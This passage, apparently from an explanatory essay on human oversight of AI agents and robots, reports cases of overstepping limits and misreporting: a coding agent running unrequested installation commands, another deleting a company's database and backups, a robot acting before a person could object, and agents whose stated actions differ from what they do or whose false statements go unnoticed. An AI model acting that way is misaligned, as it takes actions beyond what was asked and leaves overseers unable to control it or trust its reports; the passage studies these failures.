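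People also interrupt when an unwanted action is obvious. In one example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, a user asked the agent to edit a README file, but it began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

Users do not always notice an agent's less obvious mistakes. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people worked with an assistant that wrote out its plan for everyday tasks such as setting alarms and booking flights. Their trust matched the quality of the plan only half the time. Three of the six original plans were correct, so a person who trusted every plan without reading it would have done equally well. About half of the participants could edit the plans, however, which complicates the comparison. *ReIn* (2026) cites earlier studies in which users often failed to recognise an agent's false statements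 during the conversation.

People may also notice a mistake too late. In the robot trial by Ghose and colleagues, a participant marked pouring oil into a bowl as a mistake, but only in a review at the end. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds.

Announcing an interpretation of a request is useful only if the robot then waits long enough for the person to object. The G1 phrased its interpretation as a question, but it sent the walking command in the same turn.

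The announcement also has to match the movement. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) studied people supervising agents through multi-step tasks and found that the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out. A person could therefore approve a sensible plan and get a different action. With the punch, there would have been no plan to approve, because the language model hadn't planned any movement.
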